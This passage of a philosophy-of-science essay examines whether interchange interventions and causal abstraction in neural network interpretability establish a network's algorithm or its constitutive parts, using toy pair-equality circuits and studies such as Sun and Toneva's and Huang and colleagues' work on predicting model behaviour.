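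They present this algorithm as a constructive abstraction. It gives the right answer on every ordinary input, but it fails an interchange test. Suppose the base is 2 and 5 and the source is 9 and 1. Setting the first two units to their source values, 8 and 0, makes the output (8 + 0 + 7)/2 = 7.5. Under the algorithm, the output should be 2, the first number of the base. The test fails because the network never selects one of the numbers, and its output depends on the size of the difference between them, which the merge discarded.

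Dropping a variable leaves it out of the description without grouping parts or coarsening the description of any one part. For the adding machine, this would mean describing how the keys affect the total without mentioning the gears between them. Geiger and colleagues relate this step to the idea of an insensitive cause, which has the same effect even when background conditions change. That idea fits a unit with no influence on the answer, but not units 5 and 6 of the pair-equality network, because the three-step algorithm's predictions hold only while nobody interferes with those units.

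### Whether an algorithm describes parts

Someone could argue from this that "the network implements this algorithm" is a claim about description, not about parts. Craver points out that an algorithm is neither located inside the computation nor one of its stages. The three-step algorithm and the two-variable model, which goes straight from the objects to the answer, both cover the pair-equality network from its inputs to its output, and both fit perfectly. Neither is a part of the network, and they differ only in how much detail they include. Geiger and colleagues also define implementation as a relation between two causal models, so one must describe a brain as a causal model before claiming that it implements an algorithm.

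One reply is that a description can describe parts. A wiring diagram is accurate only if the wires run as drawn, even though the diagram isn't part of the wiring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a similar requirement that David Kaplan and Craver proposed for explanatory models in neuroscience. The variables in such a model must correspond to components of the mechanism or to their activities, properties and organisation, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between components. The model may omit details but must include some. The perfect alignment of the pair-equality network seems to meet this requirement, because B1 and B2 each have their own group of units and the answer causally depends on both groups as the algorithm describes. On this view, the aligned groups are the parts, and the algorithm describes how they are organised.

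The reply is convincing for that network but not for every alignment. In the paper on implementation, Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit for the same task that has two intermediate variables, D1 and D2. D1 records whether the first pair is equal. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D2, so destroying D1 would not change the output. No component of the circuit separately computes whether the second pair is equal.

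We can replace D2 with a new coordinate that is 1 if D1 and D2 agree and 0 if they don't. The new coordinate is 1 exactly when the second pair is equal, and after this change the circuit matches the three-step algorithm perfectly. But to set "the first pair is equal" to "no", an experimenter must both change D1 and replace the rule for D2 with one that considers only the second pair. B1 and B2 therefore correspond to coordinated changes across the circuit, not to separate components. Geiger and colleagues accept this as a minimal kind of implementation, although they recognise that many would deny that the circuit really uses the algorithm.

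A unit in an artificial network may not be a part of anything physical. Craver's working parts take up some of the space that the whole occupies, whereas a unit is usually a number that a program calculates, and the computer may store it in a different place on each run. The general paper on causal abstraction presents assembly code as a less detailed but fully accurate description of what a computer's hardware does with bits of memory. A network's units are likewise variables in a description of what the chips do. They are parts of the network as programmers define it, which is the system interpretability researchers want to explain, but not necessarily parts of the machine that runs it.

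The contrast between parts and descriptions is less sharp in biology, too. Craver accepts that scientists divide the same cell differently depending on what they want to explain. Camillo Golgi, who stained nerve cells to make them visible, would have listed their organs and the features of their shape, while Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who studied electrical signals, would have listed membranes, ionic conductances and voltage gradients. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that Craver has to go further, because if the functions of parts depend on a scientist's perspective, then so do the levels of a mechanism.

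Even if that is right, the two kinds of level differ in what experiments can settle once a researcher has chosen what to explain. If the question is how nerve cells send signals, experiments can show whether a particular membrane channel contributes. But if the question is how a network compares pairs, the two-variable model and the three-step algorithm are both accurate, and no experiment on the network could show that one of them has the correct amount of detail.

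### One algorithm in different networks

Philosophers call a property multiply realisable if different underlying arrangements can produce it. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be identical to one type of brain activity if animals with very different nervous systems feel it. Gualtiero Piccinini counts a property as multiply realised only if the arrangements produce it by different mechanisms. A spring trap and a glue trap meet this condition because they catch mice by different mechanisms. Two common kinds of corkscrew don't, because although they look different, both work by screwing into the cork and pulling it out.

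Networks that share an algorithm can differ as much as the traps do. Consider a second made-up network for the pair-equality task, with these units for the first pair:

- unit 1 = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), which is 1 only for the pair 1, 1
- unit 2 = ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂), which is 1 only for the pair 0, 0

Units 3 and 4 do the same for the second pair. The sum of each pair's units is 1 if the pair is equal and 0 if it isn't. Two more units compute the difference between the sums in each direction, and the output adds these two differences. As in the original network, an output of 0 means "same relation".

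The three-step algorithm fits both networks with an IIA of 100 per cent. But the first layer detects mismatches in the original network and matches in the second, so the same damage affects them differently. The table shows the effects of setting units 1 and 2 to zero.

| Input | Original network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | stays "same" | changes from "same" to "different" |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | changes from "different" to "same" | stays "different" |

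Someone who knew only that both networks implement the algorithm couldn't predict these results. They would also need the alignment, which shows that two zeros mean "equal" in the original network and "unequal" in the second. A biologist who damaged the corresponding cells in two animals might conclude that the animals solve the task differently, when in fact they use the same three-step algorithm and differ only in mechanism.

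Sun and Toneva tried to detect shared algorithms in real networks without first working out what the algorithms are. They start from the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method makes variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task and compares activations. If a network resembles its own variants no more than it resembles the other network, the pair scores 1. If its own variants are always closer, the pair scores 0.

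Sun and Toneva first tested this on their networks that check a list of numbers by sorting or counting. Two networks with the same algorithm scored high even when their architectures and weights differed. They then compared language models that complete a sentence with the right person's name. Earlier studies had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 share one circuit for this task, and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Larger Pythia models use more components for the task but keep the same interpretation, so models can share an interpretation without having matching components. Two of the Pythia models resembled a GPT-2 model more than expected, which Sun and Toneva couldn't fully explain.

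High scores from this method are more informative than low ones. The method counts two networks as similar if a linear map can turn the activations of each into those of the other. The two pair-equality networks would score low. The original network has the same hidden activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the second network has different activations for them, so no map could recover the second network's activations from the original's. Mapping in the other direction fails too, because the second network has the same activations for (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the original's differ. A method that compares activations could therefore miss an algorithm that two networks share.

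Whether the networks share an algorithm also depends on how much detail the algorithm includes. If it needs a separate variable for each kind of unequal pair, the second network no longer fits, because its hidden units don't distinguish 1, 0 from 0, 1. Sun and Toneva therefore speak of an interpretation instead of an algorithm in general, and an interpretation is always relative to a chosen level of abstraction. At the most detailed level, the interpretation is the network's own circuit with a single permitted alignment, and only a network with identical weights would share it.

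## Whether the test settles constitution or only implementation

Two networks can share an algorithm without sharing any parts, so an experiment that identifies the algorithm might leave the parts unknown. That depends on what implementation and constitutive relevance are, and philosophers disagree about both. Some hold that a network can carry out an algorithm even though no part of it performs one of the steps, while others hold that this is impossible by definition.

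### Implementation under any change of coordinates

In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues hold that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after a permitted change of coordinates. They are inclined to accept this definition even if every change of coordinates is permitted.

They know the drawback, since Sutter and colleagues had proved that without a limit, almost any network implements every algorithm for the task it performs. They accept it because they follow Woodward's view that explaining something means identifying what makes a difference to it and saying what would have happened if things had been otherwise. On his view, this makes it possible, at least in principle, to control the thing explained.

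A match under any reversible change of coordinates provides all of this. For every what-if question about the algorithm, some operation on the system produces the predicted result. The operations are also modular, so an experimenter can set one variable without disturbing the others, and can set two variables in either order. Excluding bizarre maps therefore requires a criterion other than control, such as an argument that some ways of dividing a system are more natural than others, or a separate theory of what the system's states represent.

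Geiger and colleagues see something constructive in the theorem. They compare it to older results such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that any good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People usually welcome such results because they let us infer something about an agent's internal structure from its success. The proof of the theorem about networks similarly provides a method for controlling a network by means of any suitable algorithm, although the method may be impossible to carry out in practice.

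### A circuit with an idle part

The hard case for this definition is the small circuit in which D1 records whether the first pair is equal, D2 computes the final answer from all four objects, and only D2 feeds the output.

To find the three-step algorithm's variables in this circuit, we let B1 be D1, and let B2 be 1 whenever D1 and D2 agree.

| First pair | Second pair | D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
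| equal | equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| unequal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| equal | unequal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| unequal | unequal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B2 correctly records whether the second pair is equal.

The match must also hold under interventions. Suppose an experimenter wants to set B1 to 0 and leave B2 alone. With B1 at 0, the algorithm answers "same" only if the second pair is unequal. The experimenter therefore has to fix D1 at 0 and also replace D2's rule with the exclusive-or of the second pair. (At least one copy of the paper gives the operations for setting B1 to 1 at this point.)

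On the input 1, 1, 0, 0, for example, D1 and D2 are both 1 and the circuit answers "same". After the intervention both are 0, so the circuit answers "different". D1 and D2 still agree, so B2 is still 1, as it should be. The algorithm also gives "different" when B1 is 0 and B2 is 1. The circuit and the algorithm match in the other cases too, so the circuit implements the algorithm under the definition.

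Setting B2 is stranger. The experimenter sets it to 1 by making D2 copy D1, and to 0 by making D2 the opposite of D1. D1 then does affect the output, but only through a connection that the experimenter has added.

If we instead set D1 to 0 and leave D2 alone, the answer stays the same on every input. D1 therefore passes the top-down half of mutual manipulability and fails the bottom-up half, as blood flow does in Craver's example. Baumgartner and Casini quote Craver's rule, which excludes such "sterile effects" by requiring the bottom-up experiment to succeed. By that rule D1 isn't a component, so the circuit has no component for either step, even though it implements an algorithm with a separate step for each pair.

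In the new coordinates, no variable looks idle. Setting D1 to 0 on the input 1, 1, 0, 0 changes B1 from 1 to 0, but it also changes B2 from 1 to 0 because D1 and D2 no longer agree. The two changes cancel, so the algorithm correctly predicts that the answer stays the same. The definition therefore can't be used to detect that D1 is idle, because the same fact can be described as two active variables whose effects cancel.

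The control it offers is also less impressive than it sounds. In an interchange intervention on B1, the experimenter takes B1 from the source, keeps B2 from the base and converts the result back into D1 and D2. The map always sets D2 to the algorithm's answer, and the output copies D2, so all 256 swaps succeed. In fairness to Geiger and colleagues, the map is one short rule that covers every input, which makes it much less contrived than the lookup table in the theorem.

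*Parasite Features* distinguishes a feature's input side, which determines its value on each input, from its output side, which determines what changes when that value changes. The coordinate for B1 gets its input side from D1 and its output side from D2. In a parasite, the two sides are causally unrelated. This coordinate is not a clear case of one, because D2 depends on the first pair.

If we allowed only linear maps, this circuit would not count as implementing the algorithm. When a swap should change D1 from 0 to 1 and D2 is the same in the base and the source, the answer must flip. The swap therefore has to raise D2 if it was 0 and lower it if it was 1. A linear swap of one coordinate can't do both, because it adds the same amount to D2 in either case. So the choice of allowed maps affects whether the circuit implements the algorithm, but not whether D1 has any effect on the output.

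D1 doesn't represent the relation within the first pair under the three conditions that Geiger and colleagues take from Harding: a state must carry information about something, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent that thing. D1 meets the first condition but not the second. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the content belongs instead to the operation that would put the circuit into the relevant condition. That may be an acceptable account of content, but an operation someone could perform isn't part of the circuit.

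### Components with functions

Gualtiero Piccinini's account of computation avoids this problem because it starts with parts. *Does Computation Require Representation?* describes mechanisms as "just systems of organized components performing functions". To explain a calculator, Piccinini would divide it into processors, memory units, input devices and output devices, say what each is for, and show how their organisation produces the calculator's abilities. One can then divide the processors into registers and circuits in the same way. *Computing Mechanisms* (2007) treats computational explanation as a kind of mechanistic explanation.

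*Miscomputing Individualistically* uses an example from Shagrir to show what the parts contribute. A device uses voltages up to five volts. We could treat the whole range as one digit, or treat voltages below 2.5 volts as one digit and higher ones as another. Under Piccinini's account, the components, their functional properties and their organisation determine which grouping is correct. For instance, circuits that respond differently above and below 2.5 volts would favour the second grouping.

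Piccinini objects that mapping accounts of computation lead to the view that everything computes, even if they include causal and counterfactual requirements. The theorem about unrestricted maps supports a version of this worry, but the theorem applies only to networks that already perform the task.

On this account, D2's job is to produce the answer. D1 has no job in this task, and no component has the job of comparing the second pair. The circuit therefore computes the same answers as the three-step algorithm without following its steps. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) supports a similar conclusion without appealing to what parts are for. It requires a system's mechanisms to make systematic differences to later states under intervention, and contrasts this with a sequence of states that someone can map onto a computation afterwards. D1 does not meet this requirement because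 it makes no difference to any later state.

It is hard to say what the components of a trained network are for. An engineer who built the circuit by hand might have added D1 to drive a warning light, which would give it a function, but not in this task. Nobody assigns functions to the units of a trained network. We could say that a unit's function is whatever contribution led training to preserve it, but training can also leave by-products, and interchange interventions show what a unit does but not why it is there. In practice, a researcher who wants to use Piccinini's account would need something like Craver's experiments to find out what each component contributes.

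A network's abstractness is a smaller obstacle. A network's units are usually not separate physical objects, so Rabiza treats a description of a network as a mechanism sketch, an explanation that deliberately leaves out some of the physical structure. Rabiza also cites Piccinini's treatment of the Turing machine, an imaginary computer whose components, a tape and a device that reads and writes symbols on it, have functions even if nobody builds the machine.

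### What a swap shows under each theory of constitution

The swap in the D1–D2 circuit changes a coordinate that mixes two components, so it is hard to use as evidence about parts. Swaps of ordinary components, such as units 1 and 2 in the pair-equality network, are better evidence, but their strength depends on which theory of constitution is right.

If Craver and colleagues are right that constitutive relevance is causal betweenness, an interchange intervention comes close to testing for it directly. Geiger and colleagues note that researchers who study mediation use the same intervention to measure indirect effects, which are the part of an input's influence on the output that passes through a given component. If replacing the component's value with the value it takes on another input changes the output, the difference between the two inputs can reach the output through that component.

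Swaps also give the correct result for Baumgartner and Casini's counterexample to the matched interlevel experiments, in which part P passes each experiment against a different background. If the base and the source share a background, swapping P has no effect, because P has the same value in both runs in backgrounds 1 and 2, and the output doesn't depend on P in background 3.

A swap can mislead if the backgrounds differ. P is on in background 1 and off in background 2. If we take its value from a run in background 2 and insert it into a run in background 1 with the input on, the output switches off, but the change in P came from the background, not the input. For a language model, the base and source prompts should therefore differ only in what the variable is supposed to track.

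On this theory, constitution can be easier to establish than implementation. A single swap that changes the answer is good evidence that a component lies between input and output, whereas implementation requires every permitted swap to agree with the algorithm. Swaps still cannot detect standing conditions, such as the delivery charge in the shopping network, which is the same on every order.

Millière and Buckner go further in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, writing that causal consistency, the agreement between interventions at the two levels, ensures that the high-level model "faithfully captures the causal mechanisms embodied by the low-level neural network model". Their claim is about constructive abstraction with no change of coordinates, so the D1–D2 circuit isn't a counterexample. But the claim is too strong even for the hand-built pair-equality network,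 because the three-step algorithm matches that network perfectly despite having no variables for units 5 and 6, which compare the two pairs.

If Baumgartner and Casini are right, constitution isn't a causal relation, and a successful swap shows much less. The swap traces effects from the input to the component and from the component to the output, but their theory requires that no cause can change the whole process without changing at least one of its constituents. A swap that changes both the process and the component is consistent with this requirement, but even 256 successful swaps don't rule out some other cause that changes the process without changing any constituent.

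In the pair-equality network, such a cause exists for the hidden units that the algorithm uses. Setting unit 5 by hand changes how the network compares the pairs but leaves units 1 to 4 unchanged. Under the No De-Coupling theory, those four units therefore don't form a complete set of constituents, even though they align perfectly with B1 and B2.

The theory should be easier to apply to a network than to a brain, because the program lists every unit and connection. Researchers could use the connections to check whether anything can change the comparison without changing a given set of units. But they would then be identifying the constituents from the connections rather than from the swaps.

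### Why implementation may not explain

Geiger and colleagues accept the D1–D2 circuit as an implementation but don't think that every implementation explains a system's success. They think this kind of causal match would be hard to improve on if we only wanted to explain one fixed list of inputs and outputs for one system at one time. But a task usually includes more than the examples someone has tested. We usually want to predict from a small sample of behaviour what the system will do elsewhere, and we may also want to predict how it will change with further training.

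They illustrate this with a child who can judge pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child uses the three-step algorithm, they should also cope with a pair of arrows that point up or down, because they only need to recognise whether the arrows match and can then carry on as before. If the child fails, B2 stood only for sameness among faces, not for sameness in general.

The same idea distinguishes two ways of building the circuit. A learner that builds D2 as a table of examples may fail on a new combination of pairs, even if it has seen each pair before. A circuit with a separate comparison for each pair would handle the combination, because each pair is already familiar. The two could behave identically on familiar inputs, and one could find B1 and B2 in both by using a flexible map.

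An algorithm that matches a network imperfectly can even explain it better than one that matches exactly. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the three-step algorithm except that it mistakes one unequal pair for an equal one. Strictly, the network implements a different algorithm with the mistake built in. But if the larger system treats that answer as an error and tends to correct it, the simpler algorithm may predict future behaviour better.

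Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also hold that what needs explaining about a network is how it generalises. They require an explanation to match the network's outputs and, in its intermediate steps, the activations at each layer. The D1–D2 circuit fails this requirement without a change of coordinates, because D2 equals B2 only for the half of inputs whose first pair is equal. However, comparing activations alone would accept D1 as B1, because it doesn't test whether the circuit uses D1.

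### Predicting when a model will be right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the variables that interchange interventions identify help predict a model's success on unfamiliar prompts. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, checking whether a price lies between two limits, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction. They took algorithms from earlier work and used distributed alignment search (DAS) on ordinary prompts to locate the key variables.

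They then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the currency format, the language of the names or the wording of the question, and the model became less accurate. For example, it completed 98 per cent of the ordinary sentences with the right name but only 71 per cent of the reworded ones.

The main method, counterfactual simulation, takes the variable's value from a new prompt and inserts it into several prompts that the model has already answered correctly. If the resulting answers match the algorithm's predictions, the method rates the model's answer to the new prompt as probably right, on the reasoning that the model has computed the variable in the usual way.

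The table compares this with the model's confidence and with probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. One probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt, and the other reads them where DAS found the variable. Each score is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. For confidence, the table gives the best of several versions.

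| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Probe at the variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Name completion, names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
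| Instruction, reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings tested, and raised the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. This advantage was less clear on familiar prompts. On ordinary price questions, the probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91, but when the currency format changed, the probe fell to 0.63 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.86.

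These results are good evidence for the algorithms. DAS found the variables on ordinary prompts, and values taken from a different kind of prompt still had the predicted effects. That would be surprising if the rotation had merely been fitted to the training swaps. Geiger and colleagues want a computational explanation to make this kind of prediction. Even a partial algorithm helped with the exam questions, which cover 57 subjects and share little except their multiple-choice format. The method still did better than the alternatives when the researchers added distracting text.

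The evidence about parts is weaker. Moving the probe from the end of the prompt to the variable raised the score by 0.07 on prices and 0.20 on names, so location matters in those tasks, but the move made no difference in the last two rows of the table. Counterfactual simulation, which also uses what the variable is supposed to do, scored higher than the probe at the variable in every row. The comparison is imperfect because counterfactual simulation also runs the model several times for each new prompt and needs no examples of wrong answers. Still, the improvement seems to come more consistently from the variable's role than from its location.

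If constitution is causal betweenness, the study supports a claim about the mechanism. When the inserted value reproduces the expected answer in other prompts, the model probably produced its original answer by the usual route. But DAS locates a direction in a layer's activations rather than a separate part. A successful insertion also doesn't show that the model would fail without that direction. Showing that would require an inhibition experiment.

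Huang and colleagues also compared the IIA of places in the model with how well those places predicted correct answers. On ordinary prompts, prediction generally improved as IIA rose, but levelled off as IIA approached 100 per cent. Some places in early layers had a high IIA but predicted poorly on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers suggest that the model easily computes the values at these places whether or not its final answer is right.

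They recommend that when two places have similar IIA, researchers prefer the one that better predicts the model's success. This is sensible advice for finding an algorithm that explains the model's successes and failures, but it would be a mistake to use it to decide which parts belong to the mechanism. A touch receptor that works every time can't explain why a worm sometimes fails to back away from a tap, yet it is still part of the mechanism for backing away.
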